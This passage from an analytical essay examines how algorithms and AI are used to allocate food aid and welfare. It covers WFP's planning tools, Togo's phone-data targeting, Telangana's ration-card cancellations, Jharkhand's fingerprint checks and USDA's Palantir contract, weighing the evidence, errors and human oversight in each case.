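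A food charity in Indiana automated the same kind of decision without a vote. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the system, which since April 2024 has matched food banks with lorry drivers carrying rejected loads. The program finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and offers the load to whichever has received less food per hungry person in its area. If five food banks in a row refuse, a human takes over.

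The rule never makes a driver travel more than three times the shortest route that passes a food bank. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went 12% further than necessary on average, and the amounts received per person became nearly equal. Mertzanidis and colleagues also prove that no rule with a limit below three times the shortest route can ensure much fairness in every case. The mathematics describes the trade-off, but the designers decided how much extra driving a fairer distribution was worth. They also assumed that everyone values the same food equally, which the bids for cereal and fresh produce at Feeding America contradict. Still, the Indiana system is in operation, and any food bank can refuse a load, which may be enough for a low-stakes decision.

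### A rule that competed for votes

People can also judge a rule after living under it. Koster and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had people do this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players each received some coins, often with one getting more than the other three, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule determined each player's share. After playing under two rules, the players voted for the one they wanted in a further round.

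The researchers first recorded how people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. An AI system then tested a redistribution rule on the simulated players and kept adjusting it to win more of their votes. Finally, new human players compared the AI's rule with rules that people had designed.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, the three others have 4 each, and everyone contributes 2. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. Splitting it equally gives each player 3.2 coins, and so does a "libertarian" rule, which pays in proportion to the coins contributed. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their own money that players gave. The rich player gave a fifth and the others gave half, so the rich player gets 1.5 coins and each of the others gets 3.8. The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who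 contributed less than roughly half of what they had, so the rich player in this example would lose nearly all of their contribution.

The AI's rule won most of the votes against the rules designed by humans. It partly offset the initial inequality and punished free riders, and many people find both fair. But three of the four players had less money than the fourth, and the AI's objective was to win votes. A rule can win 75% of the vote by pleasing three players at the expense of the fourth, whether or not it is fair. Koster and colleagues warned of a tyranny of the majority and said their results did not support government by AI.

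Food allocation would usually carry the opposite risk. Hungry households are a minority in most countries, so a system that maximised votes might serve the comfortable majority very well and neglect the hungry. The players also risked only small sums, whereas under the same rule a villager too ill to do her share of the irrigation work could lose her family's harvest.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

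In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit working on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers selected statements supported across groups that otherwise voted differently, turned them into a list of principles, called a constitution, and trained a language model on it.

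About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

Anthropic's staff still had considerable influence. They removed statements they considered irrelevant or impossible to implement, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so most judged only a small part of the list. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the public's text to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The public therefore affected a product, but the company decided which part of the text to use.

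In a comparable exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its existing rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. Participants in both exercises advised on general conduct, such as whether an assistant should take sides. They were not asked how to divide limited resources, where one person's gain is another's loss and agreement is much harder to reach.

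*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) is closer to a real allocation. It adapts a voting method for participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. Under the basic method, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. Suppose 100 villagers have $10,000 to spend, or $100 each. Thirty of them could fund a $3,000 well for their end of the village, even if they would lose every majority vote. In the new version, a committee of citizens first defines the fields in which projects should do good, and these become parameters of the algorithm. Afterwards, each participant receives a receipt showing how the method spent their part of the money. A farmer with such a receipt for fertiliser or canal water could at least see what her vote had done.

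Some researchers now hope that communities could build AI systems from parts that different people contribute. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the parts could vote on decisions, as the models did in Pittsburgh. The paper acknowledges that its own systems do not put collective governance into practice, because the researchers assembled and ran them centrally. It also suggests that votes could be weighted by contribution. In a food system, the largest farms and traders would probably contribute the most data, and so would get the most votes.

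### Taking advice and giving up the decision

The participants in Pittsburgh spent hours building an algorithm and grew to trust it, but almost all of them still wanted a person to make the final choice, even though a few thought that full automation might be more efficient. They expected the dispatcher to know things that the software did not. One employee gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Others valued the algorithm because it would limit the dispatcher's favouritism. Participants wanted the dispatcher and the algorithm to check each other, with neither deciding alone. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* likewise presents the later tool as a support for the staff's judgement rather than a replacement, though the company sells software to dispatchers and has an obvious reason to say that.

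Surveys reach many more people but often blur this difference. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. News reports emphasised that 51% of the Europeans were in favour. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion now. The question also left out who would write the AI's objective and whether voters could remove the AI. Some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

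The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey people in dozens of countries about AI at regular intervals, so researchers can follow changes in opinion. Each round includes roughly a thousand people, so most countries have too few respondents to show what their citizens think, let alone their smallholders.

A survey useful for food policy would have to ask separately about each degree of delegation, because a single question about trust in AI would miss differences in what people accept. The same person could sensibly welcome an AI's harvest forecast, accept its ranking of districts if an official reviewed it, and refuse to let it remove her from a ration list. It would also help to ask what people would compare the AI with. Someone whose local official takes bribes may accept a system that she would reject if the official were honest.

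### What experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts on the danger of concentrated power. The experts answered questions in three rounds between September and November 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

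Experts rated power centralisation fourth of 24 risks for expected severity over the next five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. It scored 3.47 out of 5, and the three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (confidence interval 12% to 25%), or 11% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

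A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so experts who gave the same probability may have had very different events in mind. The study's definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, so the ranking reflects concern about these as well as the fear that a few people could decide for many who cannot refuse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that power centralisation was among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, because there are no past cases to base a probability on.

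The panel was not representative of the world's population or of its experts. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. Each rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and specialists tend to think the dangers they study are large. It would be a mistake to read 18% as a measured frequency, but the ranking shows that concern about concentrated power is common among specialists.

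The experts rated agriculture and manufacturing, as a single category, less vulnerable to AI risks than information, finance or national security. Saeri and colleagues connect this with how little AI the less vulnerable sectors use now. The rating is therefore no reassurance about a food system that has handed its decisions to AI, because that system would no longer have the protection of low AI use. The experts also judged that AI users and the public were the most exposed to harm but had at most moderate responsibility for preventing it. The general public did not take part in the study.

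Interviews on AI and farming provide much less evidence. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, argue that concentrated power and weak regulation help AI to cause environmental harm, including damage to fresh water and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge. They interviewed six experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, two of them for the case study on agriculture and biodiversity. The questions followed the report's framework, and Schön sorted the answers into categories from it, so the interviews could illustrate the argument but could hardly test it. The researchers acknowledge this and base their conclusions mainly on published research. Two interviews cannot show what farmers or agronomists think, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

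### From "people preferred it" to "it is legitimate"

The people who eat the food had no vote in Pittsburgh. Lee and colleagues left them out because they rarely knew how the donations reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Staff often know their clients well, but a pantry manager may care about regular deliveries when a client would rather have food she can cook in one pan. All but one participant were white, and participants' average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and members of minorities later.

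The same thing could easily happen in a famine, when the hungriest families are on the move and harder to reach than officials and aid workers. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes choosing participants for each decision by the urgency of their claim, then its legitimacy, and only then their power. That order would put the families on a ration list ahead of the contractor who runs the software. An agency also should not assume that a household that ignores its survey is content. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can itself be a form of participation.

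People who are asked can choose only among the options they are given. The participants in Pittsburgh weighed eight factors that the researchers had selected from earlier interviews, partly according to whether reliable data existed. The researchers, not the participants, decided to leave out the type of organisation, probably wisely, because they feared it would bring out prejudice. When asked for alternatives to the points system, several participants could not think of any. In a region deciding how to share out fertiliser, the ballot might offer three formulas for the AI and no option to keep the village committees. A large majority for one formula would then not show whether people wanted the AI.

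People can be involved earlier, while the measurements are still open to dispute. In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, Dekker argues for designing algorithms with the people concerned instead of relying on transparency afterwards. The case study is a tool that estimates population to plan supplies for refugee camps. If this seemingly technical estimate misses 500 people, the camp receives too little food, however fairly the staff divide it.

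Preferences also go out of date. Eight of the 23 participants in Pittsburgh dropped out before they could check their models, because their schedules or jobs had changed, but the final algorithm still used all 23 models. If the charity had run the algorithm for ten years, the models of people who had left long before would still have been ranking pantries. Lee and colleagues hoped to build an open version in which people could join at any time and update their models.

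However, *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results may wear people out. A farmer who has filled in three questionnaires about water without getting any more of it will reasonably ignore the fourth. A ministry could instead let each allocation rule expire after two harvests unless the people it affects vote to renew it, and let a fixed number of households force an earlier vote. The existing rule would have to stay in force until they had decided, so that nobody went without food in the meantime.

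## Algorithms already used in food aid and welfare

Clients of the Pittsburgh pantries did not vote on the charity's algorithm. Staff at the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, likewise set the goals for its planning software. WFP works in more than 80 countries, so its tools are an example of such software at full scale. Some governments have gone further and used software to help decide which households receive food or money.

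| WFP tool | What it works out | Who acts on it | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | The cheapest mix of foods, suppliers, routes and forms of aid that meets set goals | Country offices | Recommends |
| SCOUT | When and where to buy food, and where to store it | Planners at headquarters and regional offices | Recommends |
| Enterprise Deduplication Service | Which records may belong to the same person | Staff who check each match | Recommends |
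| HungerMap Live 2.0 | Where hunger is likely to worsen | Country offices and governments | Forecasts |

### Choosing the ration and the route together

An aid agency may save money by choosing a ration and planning its delivery together, because a slightly different ration might use food that is on sale nearby. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes how Optimus combines Dantzig's diet problem with a map of suppliers, ports, warehouses and delivery points.

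The model chooses R, the grams of each food that a person receives per day. For every nutrient, the ration has to satisfy

sum over all foods of (nutrient per gram × R) ≥ daily requirement.

The same R then determines how much of each food has to reach each place in a month:

tonnage = people at that place × feeding days × R.

Giving 100,000 people 10 more grams of lentils each per day means buying and moving another 30 tonnes a month. Optimus compares that cost with the cost of getting the same nutrients from other foods. It can also replace part of the delivery with vouchers for particular goods in local shops.

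Staff might ask Optimus for the cheapest plan that covers every nutrient, with 30% of the food bought locally and delivery within three months. They can also require 300 grams of rice a day or exclude split peas. Local experts then check the result and often add limits that the model lacked, much as Dantzig did after his diet model recommended vinegar.

In Iraq this approach cut the cost of an operation by 12% without reducing the nutritional value of the food, according to Peters and colleagues. WFP reports that 44 operations have used Optimus and that it saved $273,000 in Haiti. In Bangladesh, however, the analysis showed that refugees needed fortified cereals, and donors agreed to add $0.50 per person per month so that the refugees could buy them.

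Optimus can also show what a slightly worse ration would save. In one example, supplying all the required nutrients cost $10.8 million and supplying 95% of them cost $8.8 million. The 95% is a simple average across nutrients, so with 11 nutrients, a ration could supply ten in full and only 45% of the eleventh and still score 95%, unless staff had set a minimum for each. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, since too little energy is usually worse than too few vitamins in a general ration. They were working on a better measure.

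As a rule of fairness, the model also assumes that everybody on the list gets fed and that people of the same type get the same ration. Peters and colleagues think it would be unethical to feed only those who live in convenient places, so when money runs short, Optimus normally makes the ration poorer and keeps the list as it is. Fixing the list also makes the model much easier to solve. The tonnage formula multiplies the number of people by the ration, so the model would no longer be linear if it could change both. Someone therefore has to decide who is on the list before Optimus starts.

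Optimus doesn't allow for uncertainty about prices or delivery times, so staff enter their best guess. Peters and colleagues considered a version that would plan for a range of outcomes, but put it on hold because decision-makers would have found its plans hard to understand and check. Keeping people in charge therefore has a drawback, since a plan that managers can follow may fail when a port closes, and they may only be able to approve a more robust plan on trust.

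### Savings on paper

SCOUT is used earlier, before the food reaches the country that needs it. It recommends when to buy (often just after a harvest, when food is cheap) and which warehouses to fill. WFP says SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024 by replanning the stocks of one commodity in West Africa, and another $4.2 million in 2025. It also shortened emergency planning from two weeks to one day.

On SCOUT's project page, WFP says the tool saved the $6.2 million total over two years, but elsewhere it says 18 months. WFP was already using the tool in 2023, so both could be true only if it began counting the savings in the middle of 2024. The saving works out to $3.1 million a year over two years, or $4.1 million a year over 18 months. WFP expects SCOUT to save up to $25 million a year once more regions use it, at least six times either rate.

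All these figures are the agency's own. A saving is the difference between what an operation cost and what it would have cost without the tool, and nobody can observe the second cost. The same caution applies to the largest claim. *UN World Food Programme* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2022) claims that analytical planning had saved more than $150 million, and most of the people who wrote it worked in WFP's own planning unit.

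WFP (2025) commissioned an external evaluation of its supply chain. The evaluators interviewed more than 250 people and concluded that comprehensive evidence of cost savings from the planning platforms was not yet available, partly because several were new. They found improvements since 2019. For example, food moved faster from warehouses to local partners, and most countries lost less of it. But the evaluators credited several causes, including advance buying and more flexible finance. The cost of delivering a tonne depended more on conditions in the country, such as conflict, than on anything WFP controlled.

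The evaluators also found that the tools have conflicting aims. SCOUT looks for the best time to buy, Optimus for the best ration and a third tool for the lowest carbon emissions. Headquarters gives little guidance on how to weigh these aims, so senior managers in each country decide. Some offices still keep their own spreadsheets because the official tools don't meet their needs. Managers therefore seem to keep real authority over these plans, largely because no single tool covers the whole decision. A better integrated system would save them work, but it would also make it easier to accept its plan unchanged.

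WFP's chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, says that some aid workers also try out AI on their own, outside official tools and without institutional safeguards (Mukherjee, 2026, *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*). Project pages don't show how much they delegate to AI in those cases.

### A smaller budget and a longer queue

WFP's income fell by about 40% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*. The agency had received $9.8 billion in 2024, so it lost roughly $3.9 billion. SCOUT's hoped-for $25 million a year would replace less than 1% of that loss. Even the $150 million from earlier planning tools over several years is less than 4% of it.

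Naidoo has suggested that AI could improve WFP's efficiency and the accuracy of its predictions by as much as 30–50%. The external evaluation does not support a gain that large, and the gain claimed on SCOUT's own page is 10%. Meanwhile, WFP's deputy executive director, Carl Skau, described "brutal prioritisation" and said that in Afghanistan the agency had cut off widowed mothers with many children. These families lost their food because managers shortened the list of recipients, a choice that Optimus's assumptions exclude.

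The number of people WFP plans to help is still falling. In February 2026, WFP said it needed $13 billion to help 110 million people that year. In November, it put the number for 2026 at 103 million and its plan for 2027 at 91 million (allAfrica, 2026). At least 266 million people face acute hunger, according to WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026).

HungerMap Live helps WFP decide where to look first. The version released in April 2026 covers more than 50 countries and combines the work of over 300 analysts with data on weather, prices, conflict and nutrition. According to WFP, it also forecasts food needs in 16 countries where hunger is already extreme, with support from Google. In the same announcement, WFP says its data footprint has shrunk by a quarter in a year as funding for monitoring has fallen. Having fewer surveys makes forecasts more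 valuable but also harder to check, because surveys are the obvious way to find out that a forecast was wrong.

allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) describes how WFP used the platform there. Forecasts drew attention to the district of Burhakaba, and the agency gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who leads WFP's hunger analysis in Somalia, said the team knew about the danger before it led to displacement or death. But malnourished children still filled the local medical centres, so the help either came too late for them or was too little. One district also can't show how often the forecasts miss a crisis or predict one that never comes.

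Six million Somalis face hunger, and WFP can reach one in ten of the people in need. Its Somalia office needed another $192 million between August 2026 and January 2027 to reach everyone. Renk said that stronger evidence "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable". If better planning cut the cost of feeding each person by 10%, the gain that WFP claims for SCOUT, the same budget would feed 11% more people, and the agency would reach about 11 in every 100 people in need instead of 10.

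HungerMap Live is a forecasting tool, but with so little money available, its forecasts can come close to determining who eats. Renk says it helps the team choose which communities to help first and whether to send cash or treatment for malnutrition. WFP's stated policy for 2027 is to put people with the most severe hunger first, which is the worst-off-first objective from the three-district shortage. The forecasts only help apply this objective, which WFP chose.

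allAfrica (2026) reports that the risk of famine in Somalia had receded by November 2026, although displaced people in the city of Baidoa still faced emergency levels of hunger. Food and nutrition aid to the five most worrying hunger hotspots, including Somalia, fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, a drop too large for any plausible improvement in lorry routes to offset.

### Finding the same person twice

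The deduplication service is used to find individuals who have more than one record. People fleeing a conflict may register in two camps, or two clerks may spell a name differently, and the family then has two records. WFP's *Every meal counts* explains that the software compares names and photographs and flags records that seem to belong to the same person. A staff member then makes the decision. WFP has deployed the service in Mali and tested it in seven other countries, including Somalia and Afghanistan.

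In Mali the software saved more than $431,000 in six months, and WFP projects savings of at least $4.7 million in 2026, enough for 6.7 million meals at 70 cents each. Clerks can finish checks in hours instead of weeks. The software can also recognise faces without people having to remove veils or turbans, which helps those who would otherwise have to choose between modesty and food.

The number of comparisons makes false matches hard to avoid. A register of two million people contains about two trillion possible pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would still produce 2,000 false matches. Careful staff could reject them all, but staff as rushed as the officer with 48 seconds per family might approve most of them.

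The accounts would not show whether staff had removed a real duplicate or a hungry woman who looks like her cousin, because spending falls by the same amount and the agency records a saving in both cases. Building Blocks, a WFP platform that lets 159 organisations see what aid each person has received, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. WFP credits it with avoiding $288 million of unintended assistance since 2022, nearly all of it in Ukraine. Most of that may well have been duplicate aid, but confirming it would require visiting a random sample of the people who lost assistance. WFP's descriptions of the two systems give savings but no rate of wrongful removal.

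### Togo: poverty in phone records

Deduplication requires an existing list of eligible people. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of them. Its Novissi programme first paid informal workers, mainly around the capital, whom it identified by their occupations on the voter roll. The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and academic researchers to identify poor people in rural areas remotely.

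A cash aid programme in Togo selected recipients in two steps. It first used satellite images and survey data to pick the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, which are small local districts. Researchers then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions and trained a model to recognise which patterns of phone use went with poverty. The model estimated how much every other subscriber in those cantons spent, and people whose estimated spending was below $1.25 a day qualified. They registered and received the money by phone. People set the threshold and the budget, and the system decided individual cases on its own within those limits.

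Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues compared this method with others in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). It produced 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9–35% more than methods that would have needed a full social registry, which Togo did not have.

These percentages are relative, and the errors were large. If a geographic rule missed 60 of every 100 poor people, a reduction of 4–21% would still leave 47 to 58 without help. In the rural programme, phone targeting missed about half of the people it was meant to find. Since the budget covered a fixed number of places, for each poor person missed, a place went to someone less poor. Anyone without a SIM card or voter registration was excluded before the model made any estimate.

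Novissi is still a good argument for using such a model in an emergency. A registry would have targeted aid better, but it would have taken many months to build, and people needed food before then. The argument for continuing to use the phone model is much weaker after the emergency, when the government has time for a survey.

Models of this kind also go out of date. In *Moving Targets* (2023), Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock studied proxy means tests, which predict poverty from a short list of household facts such as the type of roof. Using surveys from six countries, they found that accuracy fell by about 1.5–1.9 percentage points a year. Governments typically update these tests only every five to eight years, so the loss would reach 12–15 points by the end of an eight-year cycle. Part of the decline came from old information about families, which a new survey would correct. The rest came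 from changes in how well each fact predicts poverty, which would also require updating the formula.

Surveys in a later trial in Togo showed that Novissi's payments had improved people's food security and mental health, but estimates from phone data did not detect the improvement. The researchers think that phone records can distinguish richer people from poorer ones fairly well, but are less reliable for detecting short-term changes among people who are all poor. This limitation matters even more for food, because a model with it might rank families sensibly in an ordinary year but fail to detect that one of them had lost its harvest last month.

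### Telangana: the rickshaw puller's car

The Indian state of Telangana used a model to help remove people from a programme, rather than to add them as Novissi did. Its Samagra Vedika system links records about each person from many government databases, such as vehicle and property registers, and flags families that seem too well off for subsidised food. Linking the records is difficult because different people share names and the same person's name may have several spellings.

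*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera, reported that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications. The families received no notice. One of those refused was the household of Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller whom the state's Samagra Vedika software had confused with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The 1.86 million figure includes cancellations that did not come from the software.

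Officials were formally in charge throughout. But the state expected families to prove that they qualified, and the journalists found that officials often believed the software even when a family had proved it. Samagra Vedika had acquired what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards by visiting the families. About 492,000 households applied for a review. By July officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and found 15,471 (7.5%) of those households eligible.

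Officials confirmed more than nine in ten of the cancellations they reviewed, but the 7.5% they found to be wrong is not a reliable error rate for the whole purge. People who believed they had been wronged were more likely to apply for review, which would make the figure too high. Others had moved, died or given up after years without a card, and some officials may have relied on the same faulty records during the review, which would make it too low. Whatever the true rate, more than 15,000 households had gone without food they were entitled to, in many cases for years, and were identified only after a court intervened.

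### Jharkhand: proof at the ration shop

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports a randomised trial of fingerprint checks in ration shops in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the government on the trial, in an area with 15 million beneficiaries. The trial allows a comparison of similar places with and without the checks, which the way Togo and Telangana introduced their systems does not.

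The state already had lists of people entitled to cheap grain, but it was worried about leakage, meaning grain that the government supplied but that never reached them. In randomly chosen areas, customers had to scan a fingerprint, which was checked against their record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Shops in the other areas operated much as before.

The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop, but a dishonest shopkeeper can still hand her 8 kilograms and record 10. Collecting rations took the average household slightly more time and money. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10% less food by value than similar households elsewhere. Most people noticed little difference, so an average across all households would have made the reform look almost harmless.

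The government later began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If the records showed that a shop should have 500 kilograms left over, the government sent 500 kilograms less. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. Some shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain, and they could pass part of the cut on to their customers. This second stage was not randomised in the same way as the fingerprint checks, so the evidence about its effects is weaker.

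The software worked largely as intended, but the shopkeepers who had stolen the grain were able to pass some of the cut in supplies on to their customers. The state had assumed that the shopkeepers would bear it themselves. A more accurate fingerprint reader would not have prevented this. Sending each household a message with the amount recorded in its name and a way to claim any shortfall would have helped, as would starting with an accurate count of every shop's stock.

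### One per cent of five million households

A small percentage of errors can still deprive people of many meals. Suppose a state supplies rations to five million households of four, and the ration provides one meal a day for each person, or 120 meals per household in a 30-day month. New software flags 250,000 households as ineligible, but 50,000 of them, or 1% of all households in the programme, are flagged wrongly. An officer needs three months to review a case.

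If the state stops the ration as soon as the software flags a household, the family has to prove that it qualifies. Suppose 50,000 families are wrongly flagged, and 30,000 of them appeal and get their rations back after three months. The other 20,000 go without rations for the year because they cannot read the notice, cannot afford the bus fare or do not expect to win.

| Wrongly flagged families | Months without rations | Meals missed |
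|---|---|---|
| 30,000 that appeal | 3 | 10.8 million |
| 20,000 that do not | 12 | 28.8 million |
| Total | | 39.6 million |

Families that never appeal account for nearly three-quarters of the missed meals. Reviewing appeals within one month would save 7.2 million meals but would not help those 20,000 families, who are probably among the poorest.

The state could instead continue the ration until an officer shows that the household is ineligible. If the officers judge correctly, no eligible family misses a meal, but the 200,000 ineligible households also keep their rations for three more months, a total of 72 million meals. The software and its error rate are the same under both rules, and only the burden of proof changes, which determines who bears the consequences of mistakes.

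A rich state can probably afford the second rule. It is the better choice if a meal missed by an eligible family is at least 1.8 times as bad as a meal given to an ineligible one (72 divided by 39.6), and most people would surely rate it much worse than that. An aid agency with a fixed budget faces a harder decision. In Somalia, the 72 million meals could have fed hungry people who were not on any list. If the agency could get the food to them quickly, stopping first might prevent more hunger overall, although it would take food from 50,000 families that had done nothing wrong.

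Faster reviews would greatly reduce that conflict. If officers reached every flagged household within a month, continuing the ration until the visit would give 24 million meals to ineligible households. Stopping it first, with appeals just as fast, would still deprive eligible families of 32.4 million meals, so even the aid agency would do better to continue it. One-month reviews would take 1,250 officers, each making ten visits a day for 20 working days a month, compared with about 420 for three-month reviews. If a ministry bought the software so that it could dismiss those officers, it would lose its cheapest protection against the software's mistakes.

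## Contracts, laws and company rules on who controls the systems

Even a ministry with enough officers to check its software can lose control of it by signing a contract it cannot afford to leave. Contracts determine who may see the records, change the rules and end the arrangement, and laws limit what a ministry and its supplier can agree to. In 2026, for example, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began moving its farm programmes onto one company's platform.

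### One file for each American farmer

In April 2026 USDA signed a purchase agreement worth up to $300 million with Palantir, an American data-analytics company best known for its military and intelligence work. Much of the work is for One Farmer, One File, a project to give each farmer a single record across USDA's farm programmes. According to the Farm Service Agency's *USDA Launches 'One Farmer, One File' Initiative to Better Support Farmers* (2026), the project unites the systems of three agencies. The Farm Service Agency handles farm payments and loans, the Natural Resources Conservation Service supports conservation on farms, and the Risk Management Agency runs federal crop insurance. USDA began the project in 2025 and expects to finish it in 2028.

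Richard Fordyce, the official in charge of these agencies, told farmers in Ohio that USDA had about 500 computer systems, some of them 50 years old. *USDA Under Secretary Richard Fordyce spends time on Ohio* (Sonnenberg, 2026) also reports his claim that every county now uses the new system for recording what farmers have planted. For now, farmers still go to the county office, where they can move or split their fields on a digital map.

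A June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists what the Farm Service Agency's main file holds on most American producers, including their addresses, production and marketing data, leases, payments and appeals. To enforce payment limits, the agency may also keep tax statements, wills and partnership agreements. USDA may pass records to contractors, the tax authority and any public body that investigates a possible breach of the law. The notice describes the agency's existing file, so it does not establish that Palantir's platform will hold every will and tax statement. Few people seem to have read the notice, as its web page had 166 views a week after the deadline for public comments.

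### What the software did in the Farmer Bridge payments

USDA first used the new system for the Farmer Bridge payments, as Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said in Iowa Public Radio's *Top U.S. ag leader discusses beef and data in Iowa* (2026). This was a one-time programme that offered $11 billion to growers of crops such as maize, soybeans and wheat. The Farm Service Agency's *Farmer Bridge Assistance (FBA) Program* sets out the rules. Officials set a rate per acre for each crop, using production costs and USDA's market estimates, and the payment was

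eligible acres × rate per acre, up to $155,000 per producer.

At a hypothetical rate of $40 an acre, a farmer with 1,000 acres would receive $40,000, and the $155,000 cap would apply above 3,875 acres. People with an average income above $900,000 could not claim.

The system filled in each application using the acreage the farmer had already reported. Farmers then checked their applications and submitted them online or through their county offices. The software automated the paperwork, but officials had already decided which crops qualified and how much to pay per acre. Ali Monfre, who leads Palantir's work for USDA, said in FedScoop's *Agriculture Department kicks off $300M Palantir deal on IT, national security work* that USDA staff are "the ones who are actually configuring and making all the decisions".

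USDA's description of the programme does not specify whether an employee checked each application before payment. The farmer's own check is useful, but she has much more reason to correct an acreage that is too low than one that is too high.

The system was fast. *USDA Signs $300M Deal With Palantir* (Neeley, 2026) reports more than 35,000 sign-ups in a few days, and a columnist in *Farm and Dairy* quotes Palantir's claim that $4.4 billion reached farmers in the first five days. These figures do not show how many payments were correct. Speed also could not help farmers who had missed the December deadline for reporting their acreage, because the rules excluded them.

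### Why only one company could bid

On 12 December 2025, USDA published its reasons for choosing Palantir without competition. The department argued that no other vendor could match Palantir in combining data on this scale and monitoring compliance, according to HigherGov's summary of the notice, *Sole Source Justification for USDA NFSAP Implementation BPA*. The agreement lasts one year, with two optional one-year extensions, and USDA believed that any other vendor would cause "unacceptable delays and significant duplication of effort", according to Bid Banana's summary (2025). Sweetspot's summary adds that Palantir already had the necessary security accreditations and had connected its software to USDA's systems.

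HigherGov (2026) lists the first large order, worth $94.7 million, under "full and open competition", but records one bidder for the agreement itself. The order probably has that label because it falls under a general federal price list that many companies can join.

Each of USDA's reasons is sensible for a department in a hurry, but together they favour the existing supplier. USDA cited the connections Palantir had gained from earlier work as grounds for not inviting rivals, and every new order adds more connections that USDA can cite next time. Between April and June 2026, USDA placed orders worth about $123 million, or 41% of the ceiling, counting only the $94.7 million order and two for food benefits.

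The notice contains no terms on who owns the data or how USDA could leave. The agreement and its orders may well include such terms, but the public cannot judge them from the notice. Even if USDA owned every acreage report, it could not run its programmes elsewhere if the rules that connect a farmer's fields to her insurance and payments existed only in Palantir's software.

The timing weakens USDA's position further. If it uses both extensions, the agreement will run until about spring 2029. The department plans to have retired the old systems by then, so it would have nothing to return to when it negotiates the next contract. Rollins has said that the project would let USDA "retire 1,000 contractors", and FedScoop could not get the department to explain what she meant. If those contractors are the ones who understand the old systems, USDA would lose its fallback even sooner.

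### The case for the file and the case against it

The department's argument starts from a real nuisance for farmers, who may need to meet separately with three officials who cannot see one another's records. Rollins has met farmers whom USDA had asked to complete the same survey five times. In USDA's *Secretary Rollins Pens Op-Ed in the Des Moines Register* (2026), she promises faster approvals and less red tape. A plan USDA published in September would also reuse these records for farm statistics, so that farmers answer fewer questions. A single file can also be safer because, as Monfre points out, when separate offices send each other copies of data, the copies lose the detailed restrictions on who may read them.

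A single file also spreads errors. If the digital map records a farmer's 100 acres as 80, the mistake may now affect her payment, insurance and conservation plan, although she has to correct it only once.

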